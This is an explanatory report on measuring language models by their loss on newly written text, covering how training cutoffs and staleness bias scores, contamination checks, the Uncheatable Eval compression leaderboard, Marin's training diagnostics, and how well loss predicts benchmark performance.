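In the scientific texts that Zhu and colleagues used, bits per character fell sharply around March 2024, which they attribute to researchers writing with ChatGPT. If they are right, the texts had become more like what the models write, which would make old models seem to have improved.

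FreshBench also tests how well models predict events, and almost every model was less accurate on events after its release. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 66% on earlier questions and 43% on those from July and August 2024. But the answers to many of the earlier questions were public before the model's release, so the 66% is partly recall, and the drop overstates how much worse the model became at forecasting.

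### What newer training data adds

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025; not the team that tested the 14 models) trained models with 3 billion weights on 114 monthly crawls of the web, in order. At each stage they tested the current model on past, present and future months. From its loss they subtracted the loss of a reference model trained on all the months, to correct for how hard each month's text is to predict.

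The table gives the results for their simplest training method. Each figure is the model's loss above the reference model's, in natural-log units.

| Text | Around the latest training month | Later months | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| News | −0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
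| Wikipedia pages | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.017 |

PyTorch and NumPy are both Python libraries, but PyTorch appeared in 2016, after the first of these crawls, while NumPy dates from the 1990s. Newer training data gave no advantage on NumPy or mathematics. Most of the useful mathematics was in crawls from before 2016, and models that continued training only on newer pages gradually forgot it. Whether newer data helps or hurts therefore depends on the source.

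The later months were about three years ahead on average, so at about four bytes per token, the rise of 0.1 on news is roughly 0.01 bits per byte for each year of staleness. The two news collections in *Mind the Gap* show rises of about 0.01 and 0.03 bits per byte per year. These are rough conversions from small models, but they indicate the size of the problem.

Recent experiments suggest that developers can update a model's knowledge without making it more capable. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights and trained them further on web pages collected after their cutoffs. One pass over 6 billion tokens gave most of the benefit, compared with the 2 to 15 trillion tokens used in the original training. Five of the six models improved on questions about news from after the cutoff, and the average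 gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's average score on 13 general benchmarks changed by at most 0.01.

Only part of that gain comes from recency. The same models also gained 0.027 on questions about events before their cutoffs, probably because new crawls revisit many old pages. Öncel and colleagues scored answers rather than log loss, so their result only indirectly supports the point about new text.

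Updating a model can also make its predictions worse. *When to Review* (2026) reports that plain continued training nearly tripled the perplexity of a Llama model with 3 billion weights on factual statements from Wikipedia, including facts that had not changed, an increase of about 1.6 bits per token. The amount of old material in the new data may explain the difference, because *TiC-LM* found that models forgot old web text badly unless developers mixed some of it back in.

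### Correcting for the cutoff

Testing models only on text written after the latest cutoff in the comparison prevents contamination, but models with later cutoffs keep their recency advantage. In July 2026, A's knowledge is still 12 months more recent than B's.

Testing for more months doesn't necessarily help either, and a simple formula shows why. Let t be the month of the text and c the model's cutoff, and suppose that staleness costs s bits per byte per month. Then

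loss = difficulty of the month's text + weakness of the model + s × (t − c).

Subtracting A's loss from B's on the same text gives

A's lead = (B's weakness − A's weakness) + s × (A's cutoff − B's cutoff).

The month t cancels out, so as long as staleness grows at a steady rate, A leads by the same amount every month. The evaluator can't work out how much of that lead is skill by collecting more new text, and has to get s from another source. Waiting helps only if staleness levels off, so that being 30 months out of date hurts a model's predictions hardly more than being 18 months out of date.

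The ranking of two models can depend on s, the increase in bits per byte for each year of staleness. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.019 bits per byte on news and has a cutoff one year later. If s is 0.01, A would still lead by 0.009 with equal cutoffs. If s is 0.03, B would lead by 0.011. The published estimates of s for news cover this whole range.

One way to estimate s is to score a single model on text from each month and fit a line, as FreshBench does. The slope equals s only if the text doesn't get steadily harder or easier over time. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of text classifiers, averages results over many training cutoffs for each gap between training and test. Averaging reduces the effect of a single unusually hard month, but it doesn't remove a steady trend, because longer gaps also mean later test text.

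An evaluator can use gzip to estimate the missing trend in difficulty, then subtract gzip's change from the model's change. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. The subtraction doesn't affect a direct comparison of two models on the same text, because gzip's change cancels. It only helps estimate s, which the evaluator then multiplies by the difference in cutoffs.

The subtraction assumes that whatever makes text harder for gzip makes it equally harder for a language model. In Li and colleagues' data, the conclusion depends on how the changes are compared. On news, Llama-2-7B worsened by 0.36 points and gzip by 0.80, so plain subtraction implies that Llama-2-7B got better at predicting news after its cutoff. Comparing percentage changes instead implies that it got 2.4% worse. Percentages make more sense because gzip's rates are almost five times as high, but they aren't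 guaranteed to be right either. Gzip compresses text by finding repeated strings, so a new prime minister's name needn't make an article harder for it to compress.

Gzip's own trend may also come from the way the text was collected. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined three large web collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025. The text in all three became easier to compress with ordinary software, but the documents also became longer, which gives a compressor more repetition to use. The sharpest yearly change in subject matter came in 2017, when the organisation that crawls the pages widened its coverage. Cutting all samples to the same length and keeping a fixed list of sources removes some of these effects.

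A better baseline than gzip is a language model trained on text from the test period. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year's text and defined the excess loss as

excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on year t of the model trained on year s. (Here s is a year, not the monthly cost of staleness.) The excess was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with distance. It was also larger for a model predicting the future than for one predicting the past, so an evaluator who estimates staleness by testing new models on old text will get too low a figure.

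Few evaluators can train a model every month, but some ready-made series of models exist. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses ChronoGPT, a set of 26 models with 1.55 billion weights whose training texts end in successive years from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT, a similar set of 12. An evaluator could score such a series on this month's text and plot loss against cutoff. The text and the model size would stay the same, so the slope would estimate s. This assumes that the later models did not also get more or better data, and that staleness raises the loss of a large model as much as that of a small one. The plot should cover several test months because results from a single period can mislead, as *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) warns.

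The evaluator can also avoid most of the problem by giving more weight to sources that change slowly, such as mathematics, fiction and old software documentation. This assumes that skill on slow-changing sources carries over to fast-changing ones, which seems to be true across a wide range of models. Tan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between 80 models' rates on news and on English fiction, which presumably contains far fewer recent facts. But these models differ enormously in size, and even with a correlation this high, two models of similar ability can rank in opposite orders on news and fiction.

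It also suggests that recency has little effect on a broad average. If being out of date worsened a model's score by 0.02 bits per byte on news, one of the 14 categories on their leaderboard, and had no effect elsewhere, its overall score would worsen by only 0.0014. Recency is more likely to distort a ranking based only on news, or on code that uses new libraries.

### Lost memory or harder items

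Question-and-answer benchmarks have the same problem when their makers treat a drop in scores after the cutoff as proof of contamination. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 23,777 puzzles from an online forum where each puzzle's author confirms the right answer. It tested nine models on the same 255 puzzles, 56 of them from May and June 2026. Every model scored between 6 and 24 percentage points lower on those 56 than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier.

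The models may have scored lower on the new puzzles because they had seen the old ones in training (contamination) or because the new ones are harder. Contamination is a poor explanation for some of the drops. Grok 4.7 fell furthest, but its stated cutoff is June 2026, so its training data may have included some of the "new" puzzles. Each drop has a standard error of about 8 points, and only three of the nine drops are more than twice that, two of them for models with a June cutoff. Sharma and colleagues therefore present the result as a diagnostic and say that they cannot separate the two explanations.

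The collection includes puzzles from May and June only if someone had solved them by the end of June. That should favour easy puzzles, so if new puzzles are harder, the sample probably understates how much harder they are.

Testing the same skill on altered problems can help separate memory from difficulty. *AlgoBench* (2026) gave GPT-4o programming problems from different years, along with altered versions that need a different solution. On the originals, its success rate fell from 82.4% for problems from 2020 to 63.8% for those from 2024. On the altered versions, it fell only from 44.2% to 40.7%. If the problems had just become harder, both rates should have fallen by similar amounts, so most of the drop on the originals seems to come from the model having memorised less of the newer material. This inference depends on the alterations being equally demanding for old and new problems.

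Outdated knowledge can also cause a drop. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full collection, which the paper attributes to both contamination and outdated medical knowledge. The absence of a drop also proves little. *Test of Time* (2025) found no systematic decline after the cutoff when a language model wrote the questions from dated papers, and concludes that the pattern depends on how the benchmark is built.

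Log loss can rise after the cutoff because the model hasn't memorised the newer text, because that text is inherently harder to predict, or because the model's knowledge is out of date. The size of the rise doesn't show which of these caused it.

### Should knowledge of recent events count?

Recency should count when someone is choosing a model to use next month. They will be working with new text, and a model that knows the current ministers is more useful than an equally able one that doesn't. Fresh text is also the best guide to that choice. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all available web text with models trained only on the last five years of it. In 97% of cases, the latest year's test picked the model that would do better the following year. On general web text, a five-year-old test did so in 51% of cases, no better than chance.

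Recent knowledge should mostly not count when someone is assessing how capable a model is, for instance whether it has reached a dangerous level of skill. Lazaridou and colleagues measured the effect of older training data on two tasks. When models had to name government officials from memory, accuracy fell substantially the longer ago their training data ended. When the models could read the article containing the answer, a model trained to the end of 2008 did as well on questions from 2009 as one trained to the end of 2009, so the older training data had not made it worse at using facts it was given.

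A model gets credit for knowing who governed in 2019 but not who governed in 2026, though one can object that this line between skill and knowledge is arbitrary. Both developers could have trained on text from 2019, so a model that learned more from it made better use of the same opportunity. Text that appeared after the older model's cutoff was available only to the developer of the newer one. That advantage also disappears as soon as the older model is updated, and a user can often remove it sooner by giving the older model a search engine.

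## Reading a leaderboard built on new text

Uncheatable Eval has ranked models on new text since 2024. Its first archived release, *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (May 2024), describes its test text as only one or two weeks old. Tan and colleagues' September 2026 edition scores 80 base models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, split evenly across the 14 categories.

### The July 2026 scores

The table lists compression rates, in per cent, for the six leading models and four others. The columns for general text, papers and code show averages of the category rates. General text covers news, English fiction and the two kinds of encyclopedia article.

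| Model | Weights (billions) | General text | Papers | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.3 | 7.43 | 6.29 | 4.57 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 34.7 | 8.27 | 6.21 | 4.66 | 6.24 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 25.8 | 7.71 | 6.55 | 4.81 | 6.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24.0 | 7.84 | 6.39 | 4.93 | 6.28 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.4 | 7.67 | 6.48 | 5.03 | 6.30 |
| RWKV7-G1J-13.3B | 13.3 | 7.91 | 6.45 | 4.90 | 6.31 |
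| OLMo-3-32B | 32.2 | 8.65 | 6.53 | 5.56 | 6.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 8.25 | 6.81 | 5.60 | 6.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 13.0 | 8.48 | 7.33 | 6.12 | 7.23 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.1 | 13.75 | 10.59 | 9.62 | 11.15 |

Google's Gemma-4-31B has a clear lead, but only 0.07 points separate second place from sixth.

### What the score adds to a model's size

Larger models predict text better, so a leaderboard could be little more than an expensive way of counting weights. Tan and colleagues fitted the compression rate to the number of weights in billions, P, and got

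compression rate = 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328.

Each doubling of model size shrinks the gap between the predicted rate and 5.328 by about 18%. The predicted rate therefore falls by 0.33 points from 7 to 14 billion weights, but by only 0.22 from 30 to 60 billion.

The curve explains 91.5% of the variation between the 80 models. Its typical error is 0.29 points, compared with about 1.0 from guessing the average rate for every model. But the largest model has about 270 times as many weights as the smallest, and few people choose between models that far apart. Within a size class, the score provides a lot of information that size doesn't. For the eleven models with more than 20 billion weights, the curve predicts rates within 0.14 points of each other, while their overall scores span 0.88. The larger of these eleven do slightly worse, but the rank correlation between size and compression rate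 is 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Among models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the scores run from 6.59 to 7.60.

Tan and colleagues fitted the curve to rates that pool all the bytes, but the overall score averages the 14 categories, so subtracting a model's overall score from the curve doesn't correctly measure how good the model is for its size. For a model the size of Gemma-4-31B, the curve gives 6.51, and part of the gap between that and Gemma's overall score of 6.00 comes from this difference in averaging.

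"Size" is also ambiguous for some models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. Tan and colleagues count all 35 billion, which gives a predicted rate of 6.47. Counting only the active weights would give 7.66 and make the model look exceptional.

The constant 5.328 is an unreliable estimate of the lowest rate any model could reach, because it depends on which models are included in the fit. When Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to only the 20 models that no model of the same size or smaller beats, the constant was 5.016. The constants for single types of text are even less stable. For English fiction, the curve through all the models levels off at 6.00, and the curve through the best models at 7.48. The best models can't end up worse than the average ones, so at least one of these limits is wrong. The curves through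 the best models fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.992 for all the text), but much of that comes from the selection, which keeps only models whose rates fall as size grows.

RWKV7-G1J-13.3B does best for its size among the leaders, nearly matching Gemma-3-27B with half the parameters. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the family of recurrent models it belongs to. Kaifeng Tan, the first author of Uncheatable Eval, also co-wrote that paper, so he has an interest in how these models rank. This matters because whoever runs a leaderboard also chooses its categories and how much each one counts. It doesn't make the scores wrong, and anyone with the text and the model weights can recompute them.

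### How the weights decide ranks

OLMo-3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B tie at 6.79, although OLMo has four times as many weights. The tie is due to non-English encyclopedia articles, on which OLMo scores 9.24 and Llama 7.45. Without that category, OLMo scores 6.60 and Llama 6.74.

Marin 32B ranks last among the eleven largest models, at 6.88, because of the same category. Marin, an open project, trained the model only on English text and programming languages. It ranks fourth of all 80 models on news, and leaving out the non-English articles would improve its overall score to 6.66, ahead of Llama-3.1-8B. The published order of these three models is therefore not useful for choosing a model for English text.

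One category in fourteen can affect the overall score this much because its scores vary so widely. The non-English and C++ categories each have a weight of one fourteenth. Among the eleven largest models, though, the non-English rates span 3.54 points, enough to move the overall score by 0.25, while the C++ rates span 0.97 points, enough to move it by 0.07.

Part of the variation in the non-English scores may come from tokenizers. After allowing for size, Tan and colleagues found that models whose tokens cover more bytes tend to compress the non-English articles better (a rank correlation of −0.53). In the other 13 categories the correlation lies between −0.25 and +0.23. Training data could instead explain the non-English result, since developers who train on many languages usually build tokenizers that suit those languages.

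An average also hides that increasing a model's size helps more on some kinds of text than on others. According to the fitted curves, going from 1 to 30 billion weights lowers the rate by 29% on code but by only 19% on English fiction. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports similar differences in 255 models trained on matched computing budgets. As the budgets grew, performance on different academic subjects converged, while the gaps between regional dialects of English changed depending on the size of each dialect's population.

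### Prose and technical text

Models that score well on one of the five types of text (papers, code, encyclopedias, news and fiction) tend to score well on the others. Across the 80 models, the ten pairwise correlations range from 0.80 to 0.97, with the highest between papers and code. Model size probably explains most of this agreement, because a model with 30 billion weights beats one with 300 million on all five types.

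Tan and colleagues therefore removed a common factor from each type's rates and correlated the residuals (what was left over). They identify this factor as the overall score in the text but as the logarithm of the model's size in the figure's caption.

The reported numbers fit only the caption. The overall score is very nearly a weighted average of the scores on the five types, so a model that does better on one type than its overall score predicts has to do worse on another. If the residuals came from a fit on the overall score, their weighted sum would be about zero for every model, and the encyclopedia residuals would have to correlate negatively with those of at least one other type. But they correlate positively with all four, at between 0.32 and 0.55, which is possible with a fit on size because those residuals don't have to cancel.

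A model that predicts papers well for its size also tends to predict code well (a correlation of 0.84), and one that predicts news well tends to predict fiction well (0.81). The correlation between code and news is −0.015, so once you know a model's size, its score on code doesn't help you estimate its score on news. The overall score combines at least two separate abilities, one with technical text and one with prose.

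Llama-2-13B, whose training data ended in September 2022, compressed news from July 2026 to 7.99% of its original size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, released in 2026, did worse, at 8.25%. On C++ code, Qwen did better, at 3.33% against Llama-2's 4.37%. Llama-2 led on news even though its old data should have worsened its score by about half a percentage point, going by the lower of the published estimates of how staleness affects news compression. The most likely explanation is that Qwen's developers trained it on proportionally less ordinary prose and more technical material, though its scores alone can't confirm this.

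### Short and long documents

The common length limit on samples also affects the ranking. It cuts a typical biology preprint to roughly 15 kilobytes, so the main test mostly measures prediction near the start of a document.

On papers of up to 32 kilobytes, the recurrent model RWKV7-G1J-7.2B started ahead of the attention model Qwen3-8B-Base but lost its lead. This happened after about two kilobytes, less than a page, assuming the gap between them changed evenly with each doubling of the position in the document. Falcon-H1-7B, which combines the two designs, began 0.03 points behind Qwen and finished 0.08 points ahead.

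| Model | Design | Improvement per doubling of position (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-7B | Hybrid | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Attention | 0.426 |
| RWKV7-G1J-7.2B | Recurrent | 0.314 |

The three models ranked in this order in all four fields of science that Tan and colleagues tested. RWKV makes weaker use of distant text, but in return, as Peng and colleagues emphasise, it needs the same time and memory for each new token however long the text is.

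Training on longer stretches of text narrows the difference. Older RWKV versions, trained on stretches of 4,096 tokens, lost between 0.41 and 0.65 points to Qwen over the length of a document. Newer versions, trained on stretches of 16,384 tokens, lost between 0.33 and 0.55. A buyer who plans to feed a model whole reports should look at these results before the main table.

### The same models in November

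On 26 November 2026, Uncheatable Eval's live *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* listed Gemma-4-31B at a compression rate of 6.29%, up from 6.00% in the July table. Google had reported no change to the model. The rates for all other models on both lists also got worse, most by 0.26 to 0.38 percentage points.

The models scored worse because the leaderboard used a different collection of text, and entropy can differ between collections. The models themselves hadn't deteriorated.

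The new collection was harder for Gemma mainly in code and its documentation, which account for about two thirds of the total rise in the model's rate. Scientific papers account for nearly all the rest. The rate rose by 1.24 points on Markdown documents, 0.58 on Python and 0.50 on JavaScript, but fell slightly on C++. It hardly changed on the four general categories taken together.

Outdated training data is a poor explanation, because the news scores hardly changed. Gemma's rate on news rose by only 0.07 points, and Llama-2-13B's rose by 0.06, even though its training data is far older. The new sample of software projects probably contained less repetition.

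A harder collection would leave the ranking alone if it raised every model's rate equally, but the rises differed a little.

| Model | July | November | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 6.43 | 6.76 | 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 6.44 | 6.72 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.45 | 6.71 | 0.26 |

The order of these three models reversed. More than half of Nemotron's loss relative to Qwen2.5-32B came from the code categories, where the collection had changed most.

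Mistral-Small also overtook Gemma-4-26B, with 6.557% to Gemma's 6.568%, after trailing it by 0.02 points in July. That change is harder to interpret because the live board lists the model as Mistral-Small-3.1 and the July table lists it only as Mistral-Small-24B, so they may be different versions.

These small differences show roughly how large a lead must be to be meaningful. For ten models with more than 20 billion weights that appear under matching names on both lists, the rises have a mean of 0.288 and a standard deviation of 0.020. The gap between two such models therefore changes by about 0.03 points from one collection to the next, and a lead smaller than about 0.06 could easily reverse. Gemma-4-31B's lead over Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was 0.24 in July and 0.23 in November, well above that threshold, but most gaps between neighbouring models further down are well below it.

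### Linking two collections

The same ten models can also link the two scales. Examination boards face a similar problem when one year's paper is harder than the last, and they solve it by putting some of the same questions in both papers. Here the text is new each time, so the models have to stay the same instead. The evaluator subtracts the average rise of the unchanged models from a new model's score:

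July equivalent = November score − average rise of the unchanged models.

RWKV's developers replaced their 13.3-billion-weight model between the two lists. The new version is about as good as the old one, although its raw score is much worse (6.603 in November, compared with 6.31 for the old version in July). Subtracting 0.288 from the November score gives a July equivalent of 6.32, give or take 0.05.

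This works only if the linking models resemble the new one. Scores rose more for very small models than for large ones (by 0.37 points for Gemma-3-270M), so a link based on very small models would overstate a large model's performance. A new model that is unusually good at code would also need a separate link for each category, because the rises differed so much between categories. When the old version's weights are still available, scoring it on the new text as well is a more direct check.

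Scoring new models on old text avoids the linking problem but brings back the risk of contamination. For example, *UncheatableEval*'s results for April 2025 include SmolLM3, which was released in July 2025. Its developers could in principle have trained it on the April text.

### What developers learn from held-out text

Developers can also compute such scores while a model is still training. Peng and colleagues tested RWKV-7 on recent internet text as well as on ordinary benchmarks. Marin's account of training its 8B model is the best public record of how a developer uses text loss from day to day. It tracks the loss on Paloma, a fixed collection of held-out text from many sources. Paloma isn't new text, but the score is the same and can mislead in most of the same ways.

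When Marin lengthened the periods in which it lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the loss fell on web pages and Wikipedia but unexpectedly rose on text from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Marin traced the rise to a space at the end of every document in some of these sets, which its training documents lacked. The model had become more confident that no space would follow, so its loss rose at the end of each document. This could have been mistaken for the model getting worse at informal English.

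Formatting may also explain why the loss on one set of web pages rose sharply the first time Marin ran a final phase of training and fell the second time, after Marin had switched to a differently processed web collection. Marin didn't test this explanation.

In a harsher case, Marin accidentally trained its 32B model on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Contamination usually raises a score, but this model scored about 22 points below the weakest competing model on the standard version of the test. The leaked copies lacked the bracketed calculations that the standard version includes, and Marin concluded that the model now assigned those brackets a very low probability.

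Routine engineering choices can change a model's score by almost as much as Gemma-4-31B's July lead on the leaderboard, which was 0.019 bits per byte. Marin kept a running average of the 8B model's weights, and for long stretches of training the averaged version scored about 0.015 bits per byte better on web pages than the current weights. The benefit shrinks toward the end of training, so it matters most when comparing unfinished models.

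Held-out loss also helped Marin find faults. Near the end of the 32B run, the training loss suddenly shifted while the loss on held-out text stayed level. Marin inferred that the model was fine and the order of the training data was at fault. After it replaced the shuffling method, all the held-out losses improved.

Marin later built a tool, described in its *Perplexity Gap Analysis*, that compares two models in bits per byte on each kind of text. It also lists the documents with the largest differences. The documentation advises treating surprising differences as hypotheses, since the documents may have been in one model's training data.

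Text loss is also predictable enough for planning. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one model in a series of different sizes, reports that the team registered a forecast of its largest run's final loss in advance. The forecast, based on models that needed at most 1/300 of that run's computing power, was within 0.2% of the result.

The most important lesson for anyone reading a leaderboard is that a higher rank may not mean a model is better at tasks. In a set of short experiments, Marin continued training its partly trained 8B model on about 70% ordinary web text and 30% text from sources that developers usually consider high quality, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia. The loss on similar held-out text fell every time, but performance on benchmark tasks didn't improve and often got worse. Marin's explanation is that papers and encyclopedias contain few questions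 with answers, which are common on the wider web. Replacing half of the high-quality text with FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, improved both the loss and the task scores in most of the experiments. Seven of Uncheatable Eval's 14 categories are scientific papers or encyclopedia articles, so a developer could raise a model's rank just by training it on more of that material.

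## How well loss on new text predicts skill

Across many models, lower log loss correlates closely with higher benchmark scores, but the correlation is much weaker among models of similar ability. Marin's experiments also suggest that a developer can lower a model's loss without making it any better at tasks.

### Thirty-one models and twelve benchmarks

Huang, Zhang and colleagues published the founding study, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, in 2024. They tested 31 base models with 1.3 to 72 billion weights. Nineteen were general models, nine specialised in code and three in mathematics. In each of three areas, they compared each model's loss on recent text with its average score on several benchmarks. They measured loss in bits per character, which is almost the same as bits per byte for English.

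A Pearson correlation of −1 means that the models lie exactly on a straight line, with benchmark scores rising as loss falls, while 0 means there is no linear relation.

| Area | Text | Benchmarks | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages, September–October 2023 | 5 | 19 | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code, June–September 2023 | 3 | 28 | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers, September–October 2023 | 4 | 19 | −0.953 |

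When Huang and colleagues averaged all three areas, the correlation was −0.93, and a model's average score typically differed from the fitted line by about 3 points. They used the newest text they could get, but some models, such as Jamba and StarCoder2, came out in 2024, so their developers could have trained on it.

The correlations became much weaker when the text did not match the task. Loss on general web pages predicted mathematics scores poorly, as did loss on code for knowledge scores.

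Despite the correlation of −0.935, loss does not reliably show which of two models with similar losses has the higher knowledge score. In the published scores for the 19 general models, 127 pairs differ in loss on web pages by at least 0.02 bits per character, and the model with the lower loss has the higher knowledge score in 123 of them (97%). Another 43 pairs differ by less than 0.02, and the model with the lower loss has the higher knowledge score in only 29 of them (67%). The top two models on the July 2026 leaderboard also differed by less than 0.02.

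### The excluded Qwen models

Huang and colleagues left three models from Alibaba's Qwen family out of the mathematics correlation because they suspected that Alibaba had trained them on the benchmarks. They tested for this with Min-K% Prob, which averages the log loss on the 20% of tokens in a benchmark item to which the model gave the lowest probability. Unfamiliar text nearly always contains some tokens that a model predicts badly, so a low average means the model was probably trained on the text. The Qwen models' averages on GSM8K and MATH were far lower than any other model's. These models seemed to have been trained on the practice problems that come with both benchmarks, and possibly on the MATH test problems too.

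The test used to exclude the three models does not use their distance from the line, so the exclusion was not circular. The exclusion also does not create the correlation, since the published scores give about −0.89 with the three models included, compared with −0.953 without them.

It is harder to explain why the Qwen models score so much higher than their loss predicts. If they had memorised answers, their benchmark scores are inflated, and their distance from the line is a sign of it. But developers may legitimately train on practice problems, which can teach a model mathematics without making it much better at predicting mathematics papers. In that case, the Qwen models are counterexamples, and leaving them out would make the relationship between loss and skill look stronger than it is.

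The two other mathematics benchmarks offer a partial check, because the paper reports no signs of exposure on them. The table shows how many points each Qwen model scores above a line fitted to the other 19 models.

| Model | Average of all four | SAT-Math | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen-14B | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen-72B | 15 | 17 | 3 |

The SAT-Math results suggest that the models either have some real skill or had seen those questions too. The results on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, suggest their advantage is narrow.

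The question format may explain part of the difference. MMLU normally shows a question with four options, and the model answers with a letter. Huang and colleagues showed the model only the question and took as its answer the option whose text it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. They chose this format because some developers train their models heavily on multiple-choice questions. The Qwen and Yi models scored 15 to 23 points higher in the normal format than in this one, while LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B scored 8 and 14 points lower. Across the same 19 models, the correlation between loss and MMLU score was −0.89 in Huang and colleagues' format but is only about −0.66 in the normal one.

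Huang and colleagues handled a similar case in coding differently. The DeepSeek-Coder models scored well above the line, and the researchers suspected that the models' developers had trained them on private data resembling the benchmarks. The researchers had no reliable way to check this, so they kept the models in the analysis.

A model that falls far from the line relating loss to benchmark score is worth inspecting, but the distance alone doesn't show whether the score or the loss is misleading. An evaluator who suspects contamination needs separate evidence, such as the model's score on freshly written questions.

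### Newer code models

Xuyang and colleagues repeated the coding comparison in 2025 with newer models and found no clear relation between loss and scores. They suspected that the scores measured skill poorly. Base models often give a correct answer in the wrong format or write a placeholder such as "todo" instead of code. Some developers also add instruction-following examples to a base model's training, which raises its scores.

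To compare the models fairly, the researchers gave each one the same light fine-tuning on 4,995 examples that followed the benchmarks' formats. They took most of the examples from GitHub and tried to keep only code that the models had already seen, so that the training would teach the format and little else. Training stopped after four passes through the examples, or earlier if no more than 1% of a model's answers on one coding test were empty. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on that test fell from 136 to 1.

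One study combined language models' scores on benchmarks of writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in many programming languages. The logarithm of the combined score had a correlation of −0.956 with loss on code from projects created between May and November 2024. The correlation was the same for loss on a private collection of code.

With a logarithmic relation, each equal drop in loss multiplies the score by the same factor. If one drop raises a model's score from 10% to 20%, the next raises it to 40%, where a straight line would give 30%. Xuyang and colleagues think Huang and colleagues saw a straight line because they looked at only part of the curve. Xuyang's group reports a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the straight-line fit, but the first appears to be in units of the logarithm and the second in units of the score, so the two figures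 are not directly comparable.

The fine-tuning raised some weak models to the curve and lowered some strong ones to it. Xuyang and colleagues think the weak models rose because the fine-tuning removed format errors, and the strong ones fell because it removed the effects of exposure to benchmark-like data. That seems plausible, but the fine-tuning could also have taught some models more than others, since its data included programming problems with solutions, rewritten in the style of one of the benchmarks.

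Loss also predicted the combined score better than scores on single tasks. The fit was poor for database queries and code repair, and loss had no logarithmic relation to scores on one multilingual benchmark. On that benchmark, OpenCoder-1.5B beat the larger OpenCoder-8B only because it did better in C and C++. Xuyang and colleagues conclude that loss is not yet accurate enough to replace a coding benchmark.

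### What is left when size is held fixed

Since larger models also score higher on benchmarks, loss could correlate with skill merely because both depend on size.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. Let r(L,S) be the correlation between loss and score, r(L,N) between loss and the logarithm of the number of weights, and r(S,N) between score and that logarithm. The partial correlation is

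[r(L,S) − r(L,N) × r(S,N)] / √[(1 − r(L,N)²) × (1 − r(S,N)²)].

Across the 19 general models in Huang and colleagues' knowledge test, the correlation with score is −0.935 for loss and 0.926 for size, so size alone predicts knowledge about as well as loss does. Loss and size are also correlated with each other, at −0.908. The partial correlation between loss and score, controlling for size, is −0.60, so loss explains about 36% of the variation in scores that size leaves unexplained.

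Knowing a model's loss as well as its size helps much more in predicting coding skill. Among the ten models with 6 to 7 billion weights, the correlation between loss and coding score is −0.96. LLaMA-65B and Qwen-7B have almost the same loss on code (0.308 and 0.309) and almost the same coding score (26.8 and 26.9), although LLaMA-65B has nine times as many weights. This is probably because developers trained these models on very different amounts of code, which affects both loss and coding skill but not size.

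Even in coding, specialized models of similar size can have nearly the same loss but very different scores. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B has a loss of 0.262 and a score of 46.6, while CodeLlama-7B has a loss of 0.268 and a score of 32.7.

Li and colleagues' 2024 study of models over 83 months also holds size roughly constant, comparing the rankings of seven models with about 7 billion weights each. The models ranked in nearly the same order by loss on code as by score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems (a rank correlation of 0.96). For loss on scientific papers and MMLU scores, the rank correlation was 0.75, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with seven models. InternLM-7B was the worst of the seven at predicting papers but came fourth on MMLU. Li and colleagues took the benchmark scores from each developer's own reports, so the test conditions may have differed.

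Uncheatable Eval made the largest comparison, testing all 80 of its models on 14,042 MMLU questions. Each model's answer was the letter from A to D to which it gave the highest probability. The rank correlation between MMLU accuracy and compression rate on scientific papers and four kinds of code was −0.884 (95% confidence interval from −0.942 to −0.783). Across all 14 categories of text, it was −0.871.

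The paper doesn't report the correlation between compression rate and MMLU accuracy with model size held fixed, which could be anywhere from weak to fairly strong. Suppose size has a rank correlation of −0.95 with compression rate, which would be consistent with how well the paper's size curve fits. If size had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, the partial correlation between compression rate and accuracy would be −0.66. If it were 0.90, the partial correlation would be only −0.21.

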